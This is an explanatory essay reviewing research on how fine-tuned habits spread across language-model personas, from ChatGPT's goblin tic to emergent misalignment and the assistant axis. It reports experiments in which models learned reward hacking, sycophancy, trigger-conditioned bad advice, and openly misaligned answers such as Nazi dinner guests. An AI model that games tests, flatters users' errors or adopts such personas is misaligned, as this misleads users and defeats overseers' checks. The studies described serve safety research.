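The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Suppose a million responses contain 3,000 mentions. The 25,000 Nerdy responses would have about 2,000 of them, or 80 per 1,000 responses. The other 975,000 responses would share 1,000 mentions, or about one per 1,000. Whatever the total, a Nerdy response had on average about 78 times as many mentions as another response:

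$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI takes this as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly.

Still, a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. They increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although only answers under the Nerdy prompt earned the reward.

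Two rates can rise by the same proportion and still differ 78-fold, because multiplying both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. If training made goblins ten times as common everywhere, the Nerdy rate might go from 8 to 80 per 1,000 responses and the rate elsewhere from 0.1 to 1. The first increase would be much easier to notice, but training would have added roughly 2.3 to the log odds in both cases, much as activation steering adds a constant in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. An equal relative rise suggests that the reward changed something the Nerdy persona shares with the others.

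The figures for ordinary use vary much more. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) and the newsletter *OpenAI’s Goblins* (2026) report how mentions of goblins changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Professional | −7% |
| Efficient | down |

Goblin mentions grew about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but only 1.6-fold under Default. If the 78-fold gap between Nerdy and everything else describes GPT-5.4, and Default is typical of everything else, the gap in GPT-5.2 was about threefold. On the same assumptions, Nerdy produced more than four-fifths of the additional mentions.

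OpenAI doesn't explain why these figures differ from the nearly equal rise during training. It may be because people who choose different personalities talk about different things, or because later training affected the personalities differently. An instruction to be efficient also discourages metaphors. The habit did spread to other personalities, but in ordinary use most of its growth was in the Nerdy personality.

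### Reused answers and GPT-5.5

A habit can also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of its answers as fine-tuning examples. If an example no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins without it.

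OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. The reused answers are a plausible cause, but OpenAI reports no comparison between models trained with and without them, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from that data.

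OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* (2026), the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

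PC Gamer compared the instruction to a band-aid that left the root cause untouched. That is fair for GPT-5.5, because its weights still encoded the habit. The changes to the reward and the data address the cause, but only for later models.

*The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed the problem only because the habit involved a single noun that anyone could search for. A misdirected reward might instead change how often a model uses a tool or how it interprets an ambiguous request, and a word search wouldn't find that. This is a good point about detection. The essay also claims that such leaks are probably much more common than the known cases, which may be true, but it gives no data.

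### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. Shortly before the account was published, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of the people who rate answers for training had been very fond of goblin imagery, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026). OpenAI's finding fits this guess but doesn't confirm it, since the preference could also have come from written criteria or from another model. The reward could have favoured goblins even if nobody was fond of them, provided that it favoured whimsical answers and that answers with goblins were on average more whimsical.

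The words also appeared in ChatGPT's answers well before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) searched the author's own chats and found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o answer from 23 November 2024. It became frequent in March and April 2025, and "goblin" first appeared on 27 March. The blog suggests that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves gremlins and goblins. OpenAI made a deal to use Reddit's content in 2024 and reportedly another with Tumblr's parent company, but the author couldn't establish when that text entered training.

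One person's chats can't show how common the words were. But early mentions of goblins are consistent with OpenAI's explanation, which acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes at least occasionally, so the model must have mentioned goblins sometimes before the reward could make those mentions more common.

People had also paired creatures with computers long before ChatGPT did. A comment on *Goblin Mode* quotes an old Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system" gathers the characters that a user types. ChatGPT stood out for how often it mentioned gremlins in debugging sessions.

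The habit was also hard to find by direct questioning. *Goblin Mode* asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. In ten answers from each model, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each, and the others never did. The paper treats this and similar tests as evidence against training on human feedback as the cause. But a habit that appears in one answer in 1,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of ten, and several of the other prompts allowed only a one-word answer, which leaves no room for a metaphor. Arena, a site where people compare models, did find a change in how often models used such words across its traffic.

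Tone seems to matter too. One reader whose settings asked for a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other turn of a conversation. Ace Linguist never saw any in Codex and suspects the reason was always addressing it in an authoritative voice.

### Training a goblin habit on purpose

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training, but they can try to reproduce the effect in small models, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues did in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026). They propose that a model's default persona influences its behaviour under every prompt, while particular prompts bring out local personas on top of it. Training a habit under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default should change the default persona too, so the habit should spread to other prompts. If the persona is far from the default, the habit should stay with the training prompt.

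An experiment by Zhao's team suggested the idea. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, then gave it a system prompt that told it to refuse them. It still accepted 26% of them, whereas the original model had accepted none.

To create a goblin habit, they asked the same model to answer 10,000 varied questions as a nerdy mentor who always mentions goblins, and they kept the answers that did. Asked for the time in Perth, for example, it cited the ancient wisdom of the goblins. They then fine-tuned models on these answers under 15 system prompts. One was "You are a helpful assistant", others described characters such as an amnesiac or a merchant, and one was a string of random tokens. They did the same for three other behaviours:

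- keeping mathematical reasoning short
- sycophancy, here meaning that the model confirms a user's wrong answer
- reward hacking, here meaning code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem

With two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, this made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, the researchers measured how narrowly the habit kept to its training prompt:

$$\text{narrowness} = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}$$

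When Qwen learned to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. The difference, called narrowness, was 16.6 percentage points. For three other training prompts, the rates averaged 63.8% and 0.4%, a difference of about 63.5 points.

They measured each prompt's distance from the default persona before any fine-tuning. They placed the prompt before 10,000 web texts, recorded the model's activations at the last token before its answer, and averaged them. Averaging over many texts removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves mainly the effect of the prompt. They called the result a persona vector, and compared it with the vector for the same texts without a system prompt:

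$$\text{distance} = 1 - \cos(\text{angle between the two vectors})$$

They averaged this distance over a band of middle layers. It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. For a prompt describing a playful mentor, the distance was 0.0221, equivalent to an angle of about 12 degrees.

The behaviours tended to spread less when the distance was greater. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract reverses this relationship by using "similarity" in place of "distance".) Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may have inflated the first two figures. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to compare how well different prompts will confine a habit, not to predict how far it will spread.

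Another of their experiments shows that an unusual prompt doesn't necessarily bring out an unusual persona. They trained Llama on risky financial advice, always with a certain trigger in the system prompt, and then tested it on other subjects. When the trigger was a six-digit session number, 57% of answers were bad with it and 49% without it. When the trigger told the model that it was a homunculus, the figures were 67% and 28%. A model can easily recognise a session number, but the number doesn't suggest a different character.

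### Replacing activations

The researchers also looked for the parts of the input that each habit depends on. In a chat, the system prompt comes first, then the user's message, then a short marker that opens the assistant's turn and is the same for every system prompt. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model and replaced its activations in one layer with the original model's, either at the start of the input, which includes the system prompt, or at the marker.

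For narrow goblin habits, replacing the activations at the system prompt removed much of the habit, while replacing those at the marker did little. The opposite was true of the goblin habit learned under the helpful-assistant prompt. In a model that had learned reward hacking under that prompt, replacing the layer 16 activations at the marker reduced the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

This fits the idea of shared and local personas, but other explanations would predict much the same pattern, because any habit that appears under only one prompt must somehow depend on that prompt. A habit that appears under every prompt can't depend on any particular one, and the marker is one of the few things all the inputs share.

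### Training in two stages

Experiments that vary the distance are a better test. Zhao's team first taught some models the goblin habit without a system prompt, then trained them on it again under another prompt. The results in the table are averages over three such prompts.

| Goblin training | Goblins under the second-stage prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only (no system prompt) | 40.2% | 46.4% |
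| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage reduced narrowness from 63.5 to 4.8. Much of this drop is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. But the second stage raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts by another 22 points, while without the first stage it left that rate at 0.4%. Teaching goblins first also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy learned later, from 20.7 to 7.4. This is cleaner evidence, because the first stage hadn't taught sycophancy.

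The researchers also reduced the distance directly, from 0.0221 to 0.0014, by training a model under the playful-mentor prompt to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would without a system prompt. They then taught the model each habit under the same prompt.

| Habit | Narrowness without the extra training | Narrowness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Sycophancy | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Reward hacking | 18.5 | −0.1 |

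Reward hacking became completely general, but the goblin habit hardly changed. Removing 94% of the distance reduced the goblin habit's narrowness by only 17%. The sycophancy result is also less clear than it looks, because extra training on two unrelated personas reduced the narrowness of sycophancy to 16.9 even though it left the distance almost unchanged.

### Confining a habit

If habits spread through the default persona, protecting that persona should stop them. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for any change in how the model responds without a system prompt:

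$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the training task} + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original model} \,\|\, \text{new model})$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and is zero if the two are identical. The table shows the result for the goblin habit learned under the helpful-assistant prompt.

| Model | Penalty | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
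|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The other prompts included a noir detective, a Python programmer and a prompt with OpenAI's ban on creatures. The penalty covered only responses without a system prompt, but it also kept goblins rare under the other prompts. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that something is shared across personas. Mixing the original model's own answers into the training data worked about as well.

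The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Qwen programming problems with a loophole that let it write its own test and pass automatically. After standard training, Qwen exploited the loophole in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt, even when the prompt forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%. Under the training prompt, the model trained with the penalty solved 44.2% of the problems, compared with 45.4% after standard training and 38.0% before training. The penalty suppressed the exploit under the training prompt too, perhaps because the model now used it too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

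The penalty's main advantage for a developer in OpenAI's position is that nobody has to know in advance which word or habit to look for. But it can also block improvements, and heavier penalties reduce accuracy.

### Does the model explain ChatGPT's goblins?

Zhao and colleagues cite OpenAI's goblins as an example of a habit that spread. But they trained a goblin habit under a playful-mentor prompt that is identical to the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and that habit stayed narrow, at 61.9 points. Their model therefore seems to predict that ChatGPT's goblins would have stayed with the Nerdy personality.

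Goblins largely stayed within the Nerdy personality, where a response had about 78 times as many mentions as a response elsewhere. In the small models trained under three other prompts, the rates were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere, a ratio of about 160. Relative to its rate under the training prompt, the habit therefore spread only about twice as much in ChatGPT as in the small models. The difference looks larger partly because Zhao's team subtract rates while OpenAI compares them proportionally. If ChatGPT's rates were, hypothetically, 80 and 1 per 1,000 responses, subtracting them would give a narrowness of 7.9 percentage points out of a possible 8. A test with 1,000 questions would barely detect a rate of one in 1,000, but ChatGPT has enough users for many of them to notice it.

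Distance from the default persona doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often without a Nerdy personality. The two-stage experiment suggests that if the goblin examples in the fine-tuning data had no Nerdy prompt attached, they would have taught the default persona the habit directly, and might also have made later habits spread more easily. The reused answers would then matter more than the original reward. But OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied those examples.

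The differences between personalities are harder to explain by a shared default persona. If the habit had spread to the others that way, it should have become more common in all of them, but mentions rose by 737% under Quirky and 64% under Default, and fell under Professional. The habit may pass more easily between similar personas, or the Professional prompt may suppress all playful metaphors. Zhao's measure of narrowness can't distinguish these possibilities because it averages over all the other prompts.

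The training also differed in that every example in the small models' data contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only made goblins somewhat more likely in answers the model wrote itself. Reward hacking spread widely when Zhao's team used reinforcement learning, but they trained the model under an ordinary programming prompt. A closer test would reward a mild preference for goblins under the full Nerdy prompt, without reusing any of the answers, then count goblins under each of the other personalities.

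## How training on one kind of advice changes answers on other subjects

The goblin habit involved the spread of a single word, but fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions that share no words or subject with the training examples. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers whose code had security holes, with no warning about them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, some of its guest lists consisted of Nazis.

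Owain Evans, a member of the team, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that they found the effect by accident while testing whether models can describe their own habits. The model trained on insecure code rated itself as badly aligned, so Jan Betley asked it other questions to see whether the rating was accurate.

The trained model gave misaligned replies about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had selected because they showed the effect, and 6% of the time on a set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned replies in thousands of samples. In its other replies, the trained model might invite Gandhi and Martin Luther King, as the original would.

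A model trained on nearly the same requests with secure code gave misaligned answers at most 1% or 2% of the time. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect also did not appear when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. Training on code, even insecure code, is therefore not enough by itself to produce the effect, and the reason for the insecure code seems to matter.

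Evans told 80,000 Hours that Betley's team had also asked people to predict the result, without revealing that it was surprising, and that people had not expected it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the respondents as experts who found the result highly unexpected. But Evans calls the exercise a little survey, and neither account gives the number of respondents or their predictions. The survey is good evidence that the result contradicted expectations, but it doesn't show by how much.

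### Features that resemble a character

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the change inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each of a model's activations down into a few features from a long list. An activation might consist mostly of one feature for sarcasm and another for medicine. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

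The team compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features. They called the one with the most control over the behaviour the toxic persona feature. Marks and colleagues report that steering with this feature can strengthen or suppress misaligned behaviour, and that the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

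Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a feature the model already used for villains. The steering result shows that this feature influences the answers. Calling it a persona is still an interpretation, because a feature for malicious language would activate on the same quotations even if the model represented no character behind them.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim that such features come from pre-training. It extracted directions for four traits from versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during pre-training, then used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from early in pre-training still changed how strongly the chat model showed each trait.

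Wang's team also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. This would fit the idea that fine-tuning had only selected a different character and left the old one available. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports even faster recovery in its experiments and traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the recovery was no longer permanent, and more bad examples could make the models misaligned again. Nobody has shown that answer length explains Wang's result, but a quick recovery is weak evidence about the mechanism unless someone has checked for such differences.

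### What a training example implies about the assistant

The persona selection model explains emergent misalignment as an inference about the assistant's character. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the assistant, while "not fundamentally changing its nature" (from a shorter summary, Anthropic's *persona selection model*). Each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Marks and colleagues predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

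Suppose the assistant could be careful, careless or malicious, with the starting probabilities in the table. When a user asks for ordinary code, a careful assistant leaves a security hole 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 80%. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Insecure examples | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
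| 1 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 2 | 9% | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 13% | 86% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three would supply it about equally often, so the probabilities would hardly change. This is how the persona selection model explains both the result with educational examples and inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The model still learns to write insecure code, but doing so on request is no longer a sign of malice.

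Taken literally, the calculation makes the probability of the malicious character almost 1 after 6,000 examples, yet GPT-4o gave ordinary answers most of the time. The choice of questions may explain part of the gap because, as Evans points out, a malicious character could answer a neutral question without revealing any malice. Models also update less than Bayes' rule requires, as the experiments with prompted personas showed.

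A more serious problem is that the prediction depends on numbers nobody has measured. If careless programmers left a security hole as often as malicious ones, 80% of the time, the odds between careless and malicious would stay at 10 to 1 however many examples the model saw. It would end up with a 91% probability of careless and 9% of malicious. The persona selection model could therefore also have explained a model that became merely careless. Even then, the probability of malicious would have risen from 0.1% to 9%, so some increase was to be expected. But nobody seems to have derived it in advance, and Evans knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect.

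Other results leave less room for picking a character to fit the model's answers after seeing them. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then said that the United States had 38 states. That was true from 1876 to 1889, and someone who uses those bird names is more likely to be writing then than now. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin's answers.

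### Is there anything besides the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and set out several rival views. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and the assistant is only a mask. People often illustrate this view with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation of the assistant and has no goals of its own.

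An intermediate view is that post-training builds a simple router that chooses between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies about them, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system would still mislead the user, and studying each character separately wouldn't reveal this.

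One experiment shows that post-training can affect how a model writes the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between an easy probability question and a request for help with mass poisoning. It continued with the outcome that led to the probability question 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

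That rules out the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. It doesn't establish that the network has goals of its own, because the assistant's preferences may leak into other text. Studies of models' internals have also found features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, in which case such comparisons would understate how much post-training adds.

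They also expect longer post-training to give models more opportunity to develop something other than a persona. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical essay, goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of both current and future AI behavior. I think present evidence supports calling the theory incomplete more than it supports either extreme.

### Distance from the training examples

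Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on prompts that resemble the training examples, and they reject the persona explanation. To test this, they collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer maliciously. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each prompt were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had GPT-5.4 score the answers for malice.

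The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the malice of a single answer, because Li's team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

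The format of the advice mattered as well as its content. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, for instance, it caused much less misalignment. Across their tests, the format that caused less misalignment produced about half as much as the other, on average.

Models prompted to be evil showed no such relationship with distance. Li's team conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The result is evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, which should affect distant prompts too. But a model could also have learned a character that some prompts bring out more than others, similar to the local personas suggested by the goblin experiments.

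The directions in OLMo's activations that separate misaligned answers from good ones are harder to reconcile with the idea of a single evil persona. The directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse.

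A model that acts like a reckless doctor may be playing a different character from one that acts like a saboteur. This fits the results of *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which kinds they show.

### A line between the trained subject and other subjects

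Distance helps predict which answers will change, but not how often a habit will appear. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, by Mukherjee and colleagues, found that one can often estimate that frequency from how strongly the model shows the habit in its training subject.

The researchers fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3, OLMo-3, Falcon Mamba (which isn't a transformer) and two sizes of Qwen2.5. To create an unsafe persona, they trained the models on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports. One training answer told a new skateboarder to start with flights of stairs, the bigger the better. They then tested the models on other subjects, including cooking, cybersecurity and DIY. To create a sycophantic persona, they trained the models on answers that agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, and tested them on subjects including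 finance and sports. Another model judged whether each answer showed the persona.

Let *p*<sub>in</sub> be the share of answers that show the persona in the trained subject, and *p*<sub>out</sub> the share in another subject. The two rates approximately follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Its inverse, Φ<sup>−1</sup>, turns a share back into a position on the curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Like log odds, this scale stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. The intercept α sets the rate in other subjects when the rate in the trained subject is 50%, and the slope β sets how fast the rate in other subjects rises with the rate in the trained subject.

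After training on medical advice, the slope for DIY was 0.63 when the researchers changed only the first three layers of the models, and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. A 90% rate in medicine has a position of 1.28. If both lines had an intercept of −0.5, a value invented for this example, the slope of 0.63 would give a DIY position of 0.63 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.31, which corresponds to a rate of 62%. The slope of 0.37 would give −0.03, or 49%.

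| Rate in the trained subject | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.63 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% | 64% |

A shallower slope predicts less spread only once the model has learned the habit well. With the same intercept, a shallower slope predicts more spread when the rate of the habit is below 50%.

One simple explanation for a straight line is that training gives the model a single tendency, *t*, towards unsafe answers. Suppose it answers a question unsafely whenever *t* exceeds a threshold that varies from question to question. If the thresholds in each subject follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, then

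$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}) = \frac{t - \mu_{\text{in}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \frac{t - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}$$

Eliminating *t* gives a straight line with slope σ<sub>in</sub>/σ<sub>out</sub>. We would therefore expect a line if the same persona produced the answers in both subjects, although the fit doesn't prove that it did.

### What changes the slope

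When the researchers trained all the layers, the results for the five models fell near a common line. For medicine and DIY, the line accounted for 97% of the variation (*R*² = 0.97). The researchers varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, from 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup>, and varied weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In some runs, they also restricted the updates to a simpler form. These choices mostly moved a model along the line. In Qwen2.5 14B, different amounts of weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13.

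A developer who lowers the learning rate may see less unsafe advice about DIY only because the model has learned less from the medical examples. Likewise, if a new method halves the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects, researchers have to check whether it also reduced unsafe advice in the subject the model was trained on.

Training only the last three layers did produce a lower slope than training the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects for the unsafe persona. Because the lines can also have different intercepts, Mukherjee's team compared runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers in the trained subject. Training the last layers lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of only 2 percentage points overall, but by 28 points among runs with at least 50% unsafe answers in the trained subject.

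This is hard to explain with a single tendency, because the questions and their thresholds are the same whichever layers training changes. The researchers don't know the reason, but perhaps training the later layers produces a tendency that depends more on the subject. Steering Qwen2.5 14B towards unsafe answers worked best in the middle layers, and its slopes showed no consistent trend with depth.

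Changing later layers seems to keep ordinary skills, as well as personas, closer to their training subject. The researchers trained the same model to answer reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Again, changing earlier layers gave steeper slopes.

### Predicting a new model

As a stricter test, the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, so that the model being predicted had no influence on the line. The median *R*² was 0.67 for the unsafe persona and 0.94 for sycophancy. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the new model's average every time. Seven of the 50 tests with the unsafe persona scored below zero.

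The typical error was almost the same for both, at about 10 percentage points. Much of the difference between 0.67 and 0.94 may therefore come from how widely the rates varied, since the same error lowers *R*² more when the rates vary less. An error of 10 points is small if the predicted rate is 60%, but large for a developer trying to tell a rate of 1% from one of 11%.

OLMo-3 was the clearest exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A developer who relied on the other models' line would have overestimated how quickly OLMo-3's unsafe medical advice increased.

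Sycophancy, by contrast, appeared in other subjects at about the same rate as in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers changed. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The form of the questions may be part of the reason. In both training examples the paper prints, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the questions about finance and sports have the same form, they may closely match the training examples in the feature that matters, despite the new subject. This would fit Li's finding about format.

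The rates also depend heavily on the criteria used to judge the answers. Mukherjee's team judged the same 547,156 answers by their own criteria and by those of Betley's team. They found 25.4% unsafe by their own criteria and 4.3% misaligned by Betley's. The straight lines appeared with both, so the relationship is more reliable than any particular rate. But most of the unsafe answers don't meet the stricter standard, and a careless adviser could have given many of them, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about how bad advice spreads than about how malice does.

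### Models trained on survey answers

Training can also have a harmless aim, such as making a model's answers match the range of answers the public gives, rather than those of one character. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on American opinion surveys. If 54% of respondents called education spending a top priority, the model learned to give that answer a probability close to 54%.

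Jo measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the survey results by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to make them match. The average gap fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. Adjusting the temperature, using the same setting for every question, reduced the gap to 0.17 without changing how the model ranked the answers. So just over half of the improvement could come from making the model more or less confident overall, which may have little to do with opinions.

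Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion, gender or COVID-19, and tested it on the others. Its answers matched the survey responses more closely in almost every case, which may have been because training on any survey taught the model how confident to be. But the largest improvements were between related topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies helped with questions about dating apps and social media. This suggests the model also learned something about which opinions go together.

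After the training, the model became less accurate and less certain on almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo shows from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its answers to open-ended questions didn't noticeably change. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over the letters A to D in surveys made the model worse at choosing a letter elsewhere. If so, whether the habit carried over depended more on the format of the questions than on their subject.

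Jo also trained a model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to questions such as what people read besides books. This model matched people's answers somewhat better on new questions, and it improved on the general-knowledge test. But it cut off about one in three short stories, and its jokes consistently stopped before the punchline.

The model may have learned to stop early because every answer in the game-show data was only a few words long. This is a simpler explanation than Jo's, which is that the model lost creative ability. After "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" the model may still give the punchline a high probability. One could test this by preventing it from ending its answer there and reading what comes next.

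## Conversations that move a model away from its assistant persona

A model can also leave its assistant persona during a conversation, without fine-tuning or an instruction to play someone else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured which conversations cause this and how far the model moves from the persona. A more extreme case occurs when researchers have two copies of one model talk to each other without a task.

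### The assistant axis

Lu's team asked three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, including a gamer, a lawyer, an oracle and a ghost. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also collected answers the models gave as themselves.

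The first principal component of the role averages had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles fell in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was almost at the professional end of this component, but much nearer the middle on the next nine.

The researchers subtracted the average activation of the fully played roles from that of the default assistant and called the result the assistant axis. A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations point in that direction.

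The scale depends partly on which roles are chosen. If a list includes many ghosts and prophets, its main direction will tend to separate fantastic roles from professional ones, and any businesslike persona will fall near one end. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, and doesn't treat it as the unique direction of the assistant.

Steering shows that the direction affects behaviour. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named Alibaba's laboratory. Steered away from the assistant end, it named São Paulo instead. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose. In base models, steering towards the assistant end made continuations of "My job is to" mention therapists and consultants more often and religious or spiritual callings less often. So the contrast between practical helpers and mystics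 seems to come from pre-training.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI.

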